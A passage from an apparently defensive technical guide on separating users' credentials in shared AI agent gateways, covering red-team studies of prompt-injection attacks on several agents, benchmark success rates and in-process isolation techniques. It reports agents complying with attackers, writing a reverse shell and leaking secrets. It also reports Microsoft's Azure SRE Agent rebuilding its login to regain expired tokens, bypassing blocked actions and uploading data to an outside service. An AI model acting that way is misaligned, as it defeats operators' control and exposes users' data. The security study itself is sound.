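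Labels cannot stop a faulty library from copying the gateway's memory into a reply, because the library does not check the token table. Bob might receive Alice's mail token in an unrelated answer. If the gateway sends automatic replies, a stranger who writes to the public inbox might receive it too. If each customer had a separate worker, the same fault in Bob's worker could send him only what that worker had loaded.

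### Attackers who can only send messages

Someone attacking an agent may not need a bug that exposes memory, because the model can read files and run tools for anyone who gets it to follow their instructions. Pirch and colleagues tested how far such an attacker can get. Their attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no access to the machine, and can reach the agent only through its message channels or through things it reads or installs.

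The researchers chose the most popular open-source agent in each of four categories. OpenClaw represents agents built mainly for broad functionality. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite in the language Rust, and runs tools in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. Nanobot is deliberately small, with a core of under 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, puts a copy of OpenClaw in a locked-down container. They mostly kept the recommended default settings. Neither OpenClaw nor Nanobot uses a sandbox by default, but Nanobot's documentation recommends one, and the researchers turned it on.

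Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to the same saved state before every run. The model was Qwen3.5-122b, whose weights are public. The researchers judged the results using a monitor inside the kernel rather than the agent's own reports. The monitor recorded events such as file writes and network traffic, including those of any processes or containers the agent started. They counted an attack as successful if it reached its goal in at least one of three trials.

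Eleven of the 16 attacks required only messages to the agent. The other five used a malicious skill, an add-on that gives the agent new instructions and sometimes new programs. This table shows the results that matter most for Alice and Bob.

| What the attacker achieved | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed another user's data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
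| Listed the agent's other users | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sent messages to outsiders from the agent's account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obtained secrets from the environment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obtained stored credentials | Yes | No | No | No |
| Successful attacks, out of 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, because these agents lacked the relevant features.

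The sandboxes blocked attempts to collect stored credentials because those credentials were outside the sandbox, where the model could not fetch them even if it tried. They did not stop one user from reading another's data, because the same agent had access to both users' data. NemoClaw's container surrounds the whole agent, so it separates the agent from the machine but does not separate Alice's data from Bob's within the agent.

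The distinction between data and credentials also matters less than the table might suggest. If Alice has ever typed a password into the chat, it is part of the data that Bob can read. Bob also may not need to see a credential to benefit from it. All four agents let an attacker send messages to outsiders from the agent's own account, which makes the agents confused deputies.

Pirch and colleagues found that none of the agents had protection against reading other users' data or sending unauthorised messages. For OpenClaw, this partly reflects the project's stated limits, since its documentation does not offer one gateway as a boundary between hostile users, though people may still use it as one. The researchers recommend that an agent with several users keep a separate session store and a separate tool workspace for each user.

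#### The same attacks with other models

To find out how much depended on the model, the researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three others.

| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw, out of 16 | Read another user's data on OpenClaw | Read another user's data on IronClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122b | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | Yes | Yes, after a change to the prompt |
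| GPT-5.5 | 5 | Yes | No |

On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 looked up the other user's secret but removed the sensitive part before returning it. Pirch and colleagues did not get the model to reveal that part before their token budget ran out. They think a more sophisticated prompt might have worked, since the model completed every step but the last. The other six attacks that had succeeded on IronClaw also succeeded with GPT-5.5.

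The drop on OpenClaw was much larger, from 16 successful attacks to five, and GPT-5.5 also prevented the theft of stored credentials there. But the researchers did not adapt their prompts for OpenClaw, to save money. The figures are therefore better evidence that a stronger model resists a fixed set of attacks than that it resists a determined attacker, who would adapt the prompts. Even without adapted prompts, attacks that read another user's data succeeded on OpenClaw with all four models.

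The study has other limits. Pirch and colleagues tested each agent on one messaging service and with mostly default settings, although an expert might have configured the agents more strictly. Because models do not always respond the same way, three trials can miss an attack that works one time in ten. The researchers also warn that their list of 16 attacks is not exhaustive, so an agent that withstood them all would not necessarily be secure.

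### What better code and better models would change

Better code would have prevented some of these incidents, so a developer might still prefer to keep one process, fix the bugs and improve the models. Heartbleed and Cloudflare's leak should not have been possible in code written entirely in a memory-safe language such as Rust. Sullivan and Broglie recommend such languages as another way to protect secrets, partly because moving secrets into a separate process had been slow and difficult for Cloudflare. But a gateway usually also loads libraries written in other languages, and one faulty library can expose the whole process's memory.

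Memory safety did not prevent the confused labels. GitHub's application was written in Ruby, the MCP library in TypeScript and ChatGPT's server in Python, and all three languages prevent ordinary code from reading past the end of a buffer. The programs read valid objects that belonged to the wrong person. IronClaw is written in Rust and also gave one user's data to another. Memory safety also does not stop a model from following an attacker's instructions, as Pirch and colleagues point out.

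Careful programming reduces mistakes with labels. GitHub stopped sharing request tables, and the MCP library now rejects the reuse that caused its fault. But these repairs deal with known faults, and the next one may come from a combination nobody has considered. GitHub's fault required a background thread, delayed callbacks, a reused table and a particular login system, none of which was a leak by itself. At Cloudflare, engineers had spent hours checking a new parser for security problems, but the bug was in the old one. It had done no harm for years until the new parser changed how pages were divided in memory.

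Better models mainly help against attackers who send messages. Models are improving unevenly. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read, found that 19.6% of attempts succeeded on average and that newer or more capable models were not always more resistant. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

Attacks succeed much less often against the most resistant models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from another benchmark, in which attackers had up to 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model on the same benchmark.

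A rate of 2.0% is low for one attacker, but anyone can write to the public inbox. If 50 strangers each made 15 attempts and the benchmark's rate applied to them, on average one would succeed (50 × 0.02 = 1). Real attackers may do better or worse than those in the benchmark. They also need to succeed only once and can keep trying after 15 attempts.

A better model might also have detected more of the misplaced logins in So and colleagues' experiment, although recent models such as GPT-6 Sol were among those that used them. It would not have helped with GitHub's cookies or Cloudflare's memory leak, because no model took part in either. With the MCP fault, the model receives Alice's mail as the apparent result of Bob's search. It might detect the error, but by then the mail has already left her side of the system.

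With separate workers, a message to the public inbox would reach a worker that had none of the customers' tokens, so the one stranger in 50 who got past the model there could not open any mailbox or repository. The model would be no harder to fool, though, and a stranger's email in Alice's own mailbox could still get her worker to misuse her two tokens.

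## Deciding who may share a process

Separate workers require more memory and effort, and some people who use the same agent don't need protection from one another. An operator can decide who may share a process by asking four questions about each one. Depending on the answers, its principals may share it as it is, share it only if the operator restricts its tools, or need separate processes.

### Who can reach the process

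The operator first lists the credentials in the process and the principals whose text can get into it. The list of principals is often longer than operators expect. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that the most common failure the company's red team found in six months of testing AI agents was a lack of access control on the agent itself. Several agents held individual users' credentials, yet any authorised user of the internal network could talk to them.

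The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and often could also collect them and use them elsewhere. The agents regularly complied when the testers said they were administrators or were debugging. One agent wrote and ran a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's machine and takes commands from it. When the testers couldn't get such a connection, they could often lead the agent in small steps to print its secrets in the chat. NVIDIA gives no rates, so it is unclear how many companies run agents like these.

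The person who set up such an agent may have thought it had only one principal, but everyone on the network was a principal. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack, so a list of permitted senders helps regardless of how the four questions are answered. Operators should check what their software does by default. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels respond to an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, but a few workspace channels trust every member of the workspace.

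People who never message the agent also belong on the list if it reads what they write, for example in emails, web pages or log files.

### The four questions

| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can any principal's input lead to code or shell commands running in the process or under its user ID? | Yes | Go to question 4 |
| | No | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Can a principal steer tool calls while another's credential is within reach? | Yes | Go to question 3 |
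| | No | Share |
| 3. Does the outside service check the real requester, or only the agent's credential? | The requester | Share with restricted tools |
| | Only the credential | Go to question 4 |
| 4. Would each principal accept losing what the others could take? | Yes | Share; keep the tools restricted if the loss is acceptable only because of that |
| | No | Separate |

#### Code and shell commands

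A shell tool makes the answer to question 1 yes, but so do some tools that look safer. NVIDIA points out that `pytest` and `npm install`, which developers use to test code and install packages, let an attacker who controls their input run any command. A second model that reviews commands will probably approve them because developers need them so often. A tool that only writes files may also be enough. If an attacker can add code to `~/.bashrc`, that code runs the next time somebody opens a Bash shell.

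If the answer is yes, the next step is question 4, because code in the process can get around any rule that the process itself enforces. Microsoft saw this happen without an attacker while testing its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. When its GitHub token expired during a task, the agent read the source code of the program that ran it, which was supposed to decide which credentials the agent received. The agent then rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.

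The answer for the gateway can be no if commands run in a different process, with another user ID and none of the credentials. The operator then has to ask the four questions about that process. Answering no also depends partly on a judgement about bugs, since a flaw in a library may let an outsider run code. A no is therefore less convincing for a gateway that opens attachments from strangers than for one that handles short text messages.

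#### Steering tool calls

For question 2, a credential is within reach if it is in the process and only a label or the model's choice decides whether a tool call uses it. By this test, Alice's mail token is within Bob's reach in the shared gateway, even when the code that looks up tokens works correctly. The answer is no if every credential in the process belongs to the principals who can steer it and is already shared among them.

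A principal can also influence later calls. Microsoft warns that a user with few rights can get a shared agent to store something that then affects a more privileged user's session. Notes, add-ons and settings therefore count as input from everyone who can change them.

#### Whom the outside service checks

If the service checks the real requester's permissions, manipulating a tool call gets Bob only what the service would have given him anyway. The operator therefore has to find out whose identity the service checks. For example, when the Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission, an administrator can lend it theirs for one action, and according to Microsoft the action fails if the administrator's own rights are insufficient. In that case Azure checks the rights of the person who approved the action, who may not be the person who requested it.

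Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent for the workplace chat service Slack, instead uses shared credentials that an administrator sets for a workspace or private channel, not those of the person who calls on it, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack*. Borah, in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, says this design keeps private accounts out of shared channels but does not establish who authorised an action or who should see the result. The agent has the same identity to outside services whoever asks, so sharing it is safe only if everyone in the channel is allowed to have all the access the administrator gave it.

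Personal tokens alone don't make a shared process safe either. The shared gateway could present Alice's token while handling Bob's request, and her mail service would accept it. The service can check the real requester only if each request carries proof of identity, such as a short-lived token from Bob's own login, and the gateway doesn't store other people's tokens. Even then, a fault like the one at GitHub could mix up two requests running at the same time. Customers who can't tolerate a single mistake of that kind still need separate processes.

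#### Accepting the loss

Question 4 is about possible losses, not whether the other principals are honest. Each principal answers it for their own property, so the operator cannot accept a loss on Alice's behalf, and an employee often cannot accept one on an employer's behalf.

How much could be lost depends on the answer to question 1. If Bob can run code in the process, he could take every credential in it. If he can only steer a tool that reads calendars, he could read the other calendars but not change or delete anything.

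### One trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw's documentation places everyone who uses a gateway within one trust boundary and states that anyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority to use them. The session key only routes messages and does not authorise users. Operators can give teammates named roles with different rights, but the documentation describes these as guardrails for collaboration rather than isolation between tenants.

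The defaults follow the same model. Any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every agent in the gateway, including other users' transcripts. The project closes without action any security report about missing per-user authorisation that treats the session key as proof of identity. It also closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* prescribes a complete gateway in its own container for each tenant when tenants distrust each other.

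A separate gateway for each trust boundary is right for agents that can run commands, as OpenClaw usually can. Its default setup is for a single trusted operator, and commands run on the host without approval. Turning approvals on would not make the gateway safe for hostile users, because approvals do not cover every way an interpreter such as Python can load code. The operator may not need this much separation for an agent that has a few fixed tools and uses services that check each user.

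### A policy engine inside the agent's process

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source library that checks an agent's actions against written rules. According to *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026), it examines every tool call before the call runs, usually in less than 0.1 milliseconds, and runs in the same process as the agent. An operator could use it to let an agent look up loan rates but not approve loans.

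*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) borrows the term "execution rings" from hardware to describe a scheme in which an agent's trust score determines what it may do. It compares a refusal to a processor stopping a program from reaching kernel memory. The processor's check runs outside the program, but the toolkit's normally runs inside it. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* accordingly classes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not kernel or hardware isolation, and recommends adding containers and network rules underneath.

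The same document lists several gaps that matter for shared agents:

- The toolkit judges each action separately. If the rules allow an agent to read a database and to post in Slack, it can post the customer list in a public channel.
- The toolkit does not keep track of the credentials an agent holds. A mail token from one task is still available in the next, where an attacker may get to use it.
- If nobody loads any rules, the toolkit allows everything, although its dashboard may show the agent as governed.

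Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that if a tool is registered under an unexpected name, rules that use its usual name don't apply to it. A strict mode that refuses anything not explicitly permitted deals with both this problem and missing rules.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects that the agent and the policy engine share one process. It adds that such engines may inspect what the agent passes to a tool but cannot control what a child process started by the tool does. The paper is proposing its own system, but Microsoft doesn't dispute the basic limitation. Its Azure SRE Agent team stopped relying on such checks because code running beside a check can modify, stop or bypass it.

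In-process rules are therefore a reasonable way to restrict tools if the answer to question 1 is no, because the model can then only request tools and the engine can refuse. If code can run in the process, the engine has to run outside it. mosiddi describes putting OpenClaw in one container and the toolkit in another beside it. This protects the engine from the agent's code, but Alice's and Bob's tokens would still be together in OpenClaw's container. Code there could also contact the mail service directly unless the operator blocked every route that bypasses the engine.

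### Relying on the services the agent calls

Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing applications, argued in July 2026 that many shared agents need no special sandbox. It said that local agents, which individuals set up with their own credentials and broad access to files and commands, do benefit from one. A shared agent, by contrast, does a specific job through a few tools. Only those tools can affect anything outside the agent, and they are typical web services that a company can protect with its existing access rules.

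If Bob asks such an agent for Alice's invoices, the invoice service refuses, just as it would if he asked on its website. This works only if the tools are fixed functions that cannot run code in the agent's process, the services receive the requester's identity, and the agent returns each answer only to the person who asked. The last condition is easy to overlook. Octopus Deploy leaves out attacks that work through the model's output because, it says, people do not typically read what a shared agent's model produces. Alice and Bob do read it, and the invoice service cannot stop the agent from fetching Alice's invoices with her rights and then showing them to Bob.

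Octopus Deploy's advice is different for an agent that can run commands. Its *Claude Agent Step security and compliance* describes most of that product's controls as ways to contain mistakes, not as barriers to a determined attacker, and says the strongest protection is choosing where to run the agent.

Restricting tools works best when the program selects them before the model sees the request. In the Azure SRE Agent, the caller's role determines which tools and credentials are available, what stored memory the agent can see or change, and which actions need approval. For example, a reader can observe the agent but not direct it, while an ordinary user can chat with it but not change its shared behaviour. Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it.

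The answers can change after the operator has approved a tool. Microsoft's team found that when an action was blocked in one tool, the agent could still perform it by another route. They also found that an MCP server could expand what it offered after they had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect this. An operator who relies on restricted tools needs to repeat the questions whenever someone adds a tool, a message channel or a user, and check for unannounced changes.

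### Four deployments

| Deployment | 1. Can code run? | 2. Another's credential within reach? | 3. Whom does the service check? | 4. Would all accept the loss? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family assistant with a shell | Yes | Skipped | Skipped | Yes, for household accounts | Share |
| Trusting team with a shell | Yes | Skipped | Skipped | Yes | Share |
| Alice, Bob and the public inbox | Yes | Skipped | Skipped | No | Separate |
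| Public support bot that searches published manuals | No | Yes, the operator's | The agent | Yes | Share with restricted tools |

**Family assistant.** Two parents and a teenager share an agent that manages a calendar, a shopping list and the lights. It accepts messages only from the three of them and reads nothing from outside. It has a shell, so any of them could get at everything it holds, but they can share a process because they already share these accounts. A parent's work mailbox would need a separate agent, because the employer has not agreed to let the family read it. Auth0, which provides login services, similarly advises against putting a personal bot in a group chat and suggests a separate work bot with different credentials.

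**Trusting team.** Five engineers can share an agent that has a shell and a repository token because all of them can already change that repository, and they and their employer accept what each of them could do. OpenClaw calls this pattern acceptable if the agent handles only business matters, and recommends running it on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container with its own user ID and no personal accounts. It warns of a real risk if everyone in a company's Slack workspace can message the agent. Adding a contractor who may read the repository but not change it would also alter the answer to question 4, because the agent's token would let the contractor change it.

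**Alice, Bob and the inbox.** The gateway can start a shell, and neither customer would accept losing their mail or code to the other. Removing the shell would not be enough. Either customer's requests could still reach both customers' tokens, the mail and repository services would still identify callers only by their tokens, and neither customer would accept that risk. Alice and Bob therefore each need their own worker. The inbox needs a third, because neither customer would accept losing their tokens to a stranger. Everyone's requests use the model API key, which can stay with a credential broker.

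A **public support bot** answers strangers' questions about a product. Its only tool searches published manuals with the operator's read-only token. Only the operator has credentials in the process, and the operator can accept strangers reading pages that are already public. Strangers could also run up the bill for the model, so the operator needs a spending limit.

Read-only tools can still leak data. If the bot can also look up orders, one customer might use it to read another's address, so the order service has to check each customer's own login. A tool that can open any URL can also send information out, because the URL itself can contain data. When the Azure SRE Agent had to interpret a screenshot and had no tool for reading images, it found a free online text-recognition service and uploaded the screenshot, which was a test image but could have been a customer's.

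### One customer and a public inbox

Suppose Bob leaves and Alice becomes the gateway's only customer. The public inbox still needs its own process, because strangers write to it. In a shared process, their emails would reach a model that can use Alice's mail and repository tokens. If the gateway has a shell, an email could lead to commands running there. Even without a shell, an email could steer tool calls that use her tokens. The outside services would identify the caller only by those tokens, and Alice would not accept the resulting loss.

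In this case, the operator is separating a trusted person from a distrusted source. OpenAI's principles for deploying agents similarly say that untrusted context must not be able to authorise consequential actions by itself.

Adding a second agent for the inbox to the same gateway would not be enough. With OpenClaw's default settings, an inbox agent outside a sandbox could read Alice's sessions. Sandboxing it would stop this, but if Alice's agent ran outside a sandbox, it could still read the inbox agent's transcripts and follow instructions a stranger had written there.

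The same problem can arise between separate processes. If the inbox worker writes a summary and Alice's worker gives it to a model that can use her tokens, the summary may include a stranger's instructions. The inbox worker can avoid this by showing the summary directly to Alice, or by passing her worker only a message number and a category from a fixed list.

Alice's own mailbox also contains text from strangers, and a process needs her mail token to read it. The operator can at least keep that text away from her repository token by giving her separate workers for mail and code. A hostile email might then get the mail worker to forward her messages, but that worker could not change her code. If the mail worker only needs to read, a token without permission to send would prevent it from forwarding messages through her account.

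## Isolation techniques that stay inside one process

Before setting up separate workers, the operator may look for a lower-overhead way to keep Alice and Bob apart inside the gateway. Several techniques can confine code within a process, and some work well for small tools.

Suppose Bob asks for the total of his unpaid invoices, and the model writes a short program to add them up. The program needs only a list of amounts, but if the gateway runs it as ordinary JavaScript in its own process, the program can reach everything the gateway can. This is ambient access, which code has because of where it runs, without anyone granting it.

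### Sandboxes built into a language

From its first release, Java had a Security Manager that could give different parts of one program different permissions. When code tried to open a file or a network connection, the library method called the Security Manager, which normally checked the whole chain of calls leading to that point. If any code in the chain lacked the permission, the call failed. A caller without the right to open a file therefore couldn't get a trusted library to open it, as the user at Tymshare did with the compiler. A library could override the rule for a single operation, as Java's date and time code did to read its time zone file for programs that had no permission to read files.

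Very few applications enabled Java's Security Manager, and most of those that did granted all permissions to all their code. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), which proposed disabling it, reports that over 1,000 methods had to check permissions and over 1,200 had to raise their own. Java's maintainers had to review every change to those methods. Java 24, released in March 2025, permanently disabled the Security Manager, and a program that tries to enable it at startup exits with an error. *JEP 486* recommends sandboxing Java applications from outside, with containers, hypervisors or the operating system's own mechanisms.

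Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers, has a module called `vm` that runs code with a separate set of global variables, so Bob's program would not see the gateway's variables by name. But Node.js's *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and tells developers not to run untrusted code in it. JavaScript objects have links to the functions that created them. If the gateway gives Bob's program even one of its own objects, the program may be able to follow those links back to the gateway's full environment.

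The library vm2 is designed to block these routes by wrapping every object that passes between the sandbox and the rest of the process in a proxy, a stand-in that checks each operation before carrying it out. The proxies have to cover every way of getting from one JavaScript object to another, including through error messages and unfinished background operations, and new versions of Node.js keep adding more ways.

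In 2023 the maintainer, Patrik Simek, announced the end of the project because of an escape so complicated that "fixing it seems impossible". According to The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert*, the project resumed in late 2025. A new critical escape followed in January 2026, and GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* now lists more than 40 flaws from 2026, several of which bypass the fix for an earlier one.

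Some of these flaws could expose one user's credentials to another. In one, a gateway that let sandboxed code use Node's HTTPS module also gave it the connection manager used by the rest of the process. Bob's program could then have received the details of Alice's requests, including her credentials. Corgea's *NodeVM observability builtins leak host process and HTTP request data* describes another, which let sandboxed code watch diagnostic events from the whole process. Those events could contain other users' authorization and session tokens.

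Both flaws required the developer to allow particular modules. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes a flaw that needed only a configuration copied from the first example in vm2's own instructions. GitLab's researchers found it with AI tools and rated its severity 10.0 out of 10. The maintainer quickly fixed it in version 3.11.7, but similar settings can still be unsafe. By 27 September the latest fix was in version 3.12.2, according to OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (2026).

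The vm2 project is therefore active again, but its maintainers expect further escapes. In the instructions, they recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources and describe the library as suitable for code from relatively trusted ones, such as plug-ins by vetted authors. Bob's invoice program doesn't count as relatively trusted, because a stranger's email may have influenced the model that wrote it.

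### WebAssembly

A developer using vm2 starts with a rich environment and tries to block every dangerous route out of it, whereas a WebAssembly module starts with almost no access to anything outside itself. Developers can compile Rust, C and many other languages to WebAssembly, a compact instruction format. A program called a runtime then translates the module into machine code and runs it inside the gateway's process.

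The runtime gives each module its own block of memory. The module addresses locations by their distance from the start of that block, and the runtime prevents any access outside it. The module can call only the functions that its host, here the gateway, provides, and it can jump only to locations the runtime has checked. It has no instruction for opening a file or making a system call. To total Bob's invoices, the gateway could copy the amounts into the module's memory, run the module and read the result, without providing any functions.

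A more useful tool needs some host functions. If the gateway provides `search_mail(account, query)`, a module working for Bob can pass `alice` as the account, and the gateway becomes a confused deputy. A safer approach is for the gateway to create a `search_mail(query)` function for each run, with Bob's token already attached on the gateway's side. The module can then search Bob's mail but can't read his token or choose another one.

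The runtime can still contain bugs. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes two in Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, both in the compiler that turns modules into machine code. The maintainers rated each 9.9 out of 10 for severity. One affected all processors and the other only ARM64. To exploit them, an attacker had to get a vulnerable version of Wasmtime to compile a module they chose. A gateway gives Bob that opportunity when it compiles code that a model wrote for him.

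The maintainers released fixes on 19 and 20 October 2026 and have not reported any attacks. Unsupported release lines got no fix. Some versions that users had installed in April to fix an earlier ARM64 escape were vulnerable to the new ARM64 flaw. WebAssembly has a much better record than vm2, but an operator who relies on it has to install updates promptly, because an escape would leave Bob's code in the same process as Alice's tokens.

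### V8 isolates at Cloudflare

V8 is Google's JavaScript engine, used in Chrome and Node.js. An isolate is an instance of V8 with its own heap, the memory that holds a script's objects. Unlike code run with Node's `vm` module, scripts in separate isolates share no objects, so a script in one isolate can't follow a reference into another.

Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's machines, puts thousands of customers in one process this way. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that the company wants every customer's code available at every location, including small ones with few machines, so each customer can use only a couple of megabytes of memory. A processor core may switch between thousands of customers every second, and many requests need less than a millisecond of work. Cloudflare estimates that giving each customer a separate process could easily increase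 processor use tenfold.

Cloudflare combines isolates with other protections. Customers can upload JavaScript and WebAssembly but not native machine code. The kernel blocks the shared process from opening files or using the network directly, so all outside requests go through other processes, which check them. Cloudflare also assigns customers to processes based on how much it trusts them. For example, a customer on the free plan never shares a process with a large business customer.

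Cloudflare moves a customer's code into its own process in some cases:

- If a developer attaches a debugger, the code gets a separate process because that part of V8 has received less security scrutiny than the rest.
- If the processor's performance counters show a pattern typical of certain attacks, Cloudflare isolates the code without stopping it, since the pattern may be innocent.
- Code that uses a lot of processor time for each request is also a candidate, because it switches less often and a separate process adds relatively little to its cost.

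Few of the reasons for sharing a process apply to Alice and Bob. Their gateway needs three workers rather than thousands, and each worker would spend most of its time waiting for the model. Cloudflare also has resources that a small operator lacks. Its systems build a new version as soon as V8's developers publish a security fix, and usually have it running everywhere within 24 hours.

### Spectre and Chrome's Site Isolation

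Cloudflare looks in the performance counters for the pattern of a Spectre attack. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will go at a branch and starts working before it knows whether the guess is right. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside an array before reading it. An attacker can train the processor to expect the check to succeed and then supply a position outside the array. The processor reads the forbidden memory before the check finishes, then discards the result when the check fails. But the discarded work can already have loaded one of two locations into the cache, a small store of recently used data, depending on a secret bit. The attacker then times a read of each location. The faster read shows which one is in the cache, and so whether the bit was 0 or 1.

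Spectre undermines language-level isolation even when the language and its compiler have no bugs. The check that should protect Alice's token is correct, but the processor executes the code after it before the check finishes. V8's developers have stated that V8 itself cannot defend against Spectre.

Chrome had always used several processes, but it sometimes put pages from different websites in the same one. A script on a hostile page could have used Spectre to read data from another site in that process, such as the user's bank. Google had already spent years preparing to separate sites to limit the damage from browser bugs, and Spectre made the work urgent. In 2018 it turned on Site Isolation for desktop users, so that each process that displays pages handles only one site. The 2019 paper *Site Isolation*, by the Chrome engineers Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, reports that this increased memory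 use by roughly 10%. Later that year Google brought a limited version to Android phones, which separates only sites where users enter passwords, and reported a 3% to 5% increase in memory use.

Cloudflare kept its shared processes and tried to make Spectre attacks impractically slow. Its scripts cannot use multiple threads, and their clock does not advance while they compute, so they can't measure short intervals directly. They can still get the time from a remote server. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (Schwarzl and Pedersen, August 2026) describes how Cloudflare's researchers tested this on the live service. Using only accounts they controlled, the researchers put a token in one isolate and read it from another in the same process.

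An earlier version of the attack leaked 120 bits per hour. The new one leaked up to 12 bits per second with more than 99% accuracy. Once the attacker has found a 40-character token (320 bits) in memory, reading it takes about 27 seconds at the top rate, down from 2 hours 40 minutes.

Cloudflare's detection system missed the attack because it isolated a script only after its current run had finished, and the researchers could keep one run going for hours. The script's constant requests for the time also made it look like an ordinary program that uses the network heavily. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years, and has since changed the system to handle long runs.

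Process boundaries make Spectre attacks harder but don't eliminate them. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) states that no complete defence is known for isolates, processes, containers or virtual machines. The advantage of separate processes is that kernel developers and processor makers already maintain defences for the process boundary, whereas Cloudflare had to build its own for the boundary between isolates.

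### Memory protection keys

Cloudflare also added a hardware check between isolates, using memory protection keys. Recent processors from Intel, AMD and ARM support these keys, which let one process divide its memory into groups and control each thread's access to each group.

On Intel and AMD processors, every page of memory has a four-bit key, stored in the table that the hardware uses to find the page, so there are 16 possible keys. Each thread also has a 32-bit rights register with two bits for each key. One bit blocks all access to pages with that key, and the other blocks only writing. The gateway could put Alice's tokens on pages with key 1 and Bob's on pages with key 2. While a thread works for Bob, its register blocks all access to pages with key 1, so the processor stops any attempt to read Alice's pages, even though they are in the same address space as Bob's.

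Switching is fast because changing the register doesn't require a system call. But any machine code in the process can also run the instruction that changes the register and open key 1 again. *ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by examining and rewriting programs so that the instruction occurs only where it is safe.

In tests, each change to the register took 11 to 260 processor cycles. At the slow end, 100,000 changes per second take 26 million cycles, or 1% of a processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second. Protecting all the session keys for encrypted connections this way in NGINX, a popular web server, added 4.8% overhead in the tests. This kind of separation is a good defence against a bug like Heartbleed, because the faulty code would have had no access to the pages with the secrets.

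*PKU Pitfalls* (Connor, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) showed that hostile code could get around ERIM and similar schemes by having the kernel do what the memory protection keys prevented the code from doing itself. To counter such attacks, *Jenny* (Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues, 2022) supplements memory protection with a filter on the program's requests to the kernel, which slowed NGINX by up to 5%.

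The number of keys is another limit. Corry and Gupta, in *Safe in the sandbox*, explain that V8 uses a few for other purposes, which leaves Cloudflare about 12. If each isolate gets one at random, a stray read from one isolate into another is blocked in 11 of 12 cases and succeeds in the other, when both have the same key. For one common type of bug, Cloudflare improves on this by arranging isolates so that no two within the bug's reach of each other share a key. Twelve keys would be enough for Alice and Bob, but with 20 customers, some would have to share.

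Corry and Gupta also assume that the attacker cannot run arbitrary machine code, because such code could turn the protection off. That assumption is reasonable for Cloudflare, which accepts no native programs from customers, but not for a gateway that loads a native plug-in for Bob.

### CHERI

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, removes that weakness by changing what a pointer is. An ordinary pointer is just a number, so code can try to read any address by making up a number. A CHERI pointer is a capability of the kind Hardy recommended. It records the address, the range of memory it covers, and whether the holder may read, write or run what is there.

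The hardware keeps a hidden tag bit for each capability. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag and the pointer no longer works. A program can derive a narrower capability from one it already has, but never a wider one. Code running for Bob could therefore search for Alice's token only in memory it had received a capability for. This holds even for native code, and the number of compartments isn't limited to 16.

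CHERI requires a processor built for it, and as of 2026 the mainstream Intel, AMD and Arm servers on which an operator would run an agent don't support it. Arm began supplying researchers with a prototype called Morello in 2022, and commercial development has concentrated on small chips for embedded devices. Existing software must be recompiled and sometimes modified. CHERI doesn't prevent Spectre by itself, and the kernel still needs rules for what each compartment may do through system calls.

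### Comparing the techniques

The table assumes that Bob's code runs in the gateway's process under each technique. The last row shows a separate worker for comparison.

| Technique | Memory | File descriptors | User ID | Outside credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java Security Manager, before Java 24 | Java's rules hide some objects; native code can ignore them | One table; checks on opening files and connections | The gateway's | In the same memory |
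| Node's `vm` module | No reliable separation | One table | The gateway's | Within reach |
| vm2 | Proxies hide the gateway's objects; frequent escapes | Reachable through any modules the developer allows | The gateway's | Hidden until an escape |
| WebAssembly | Own block; the runtime enforces its limits | Usable only through host functions | The gateway's, but only through host functions | Usable only through host functions |
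| V8 isolate | Own heap; Spectre can read across | Usable only through host functions | The gateway's, but only through host functions | Neighbours' tokens are in the same process |
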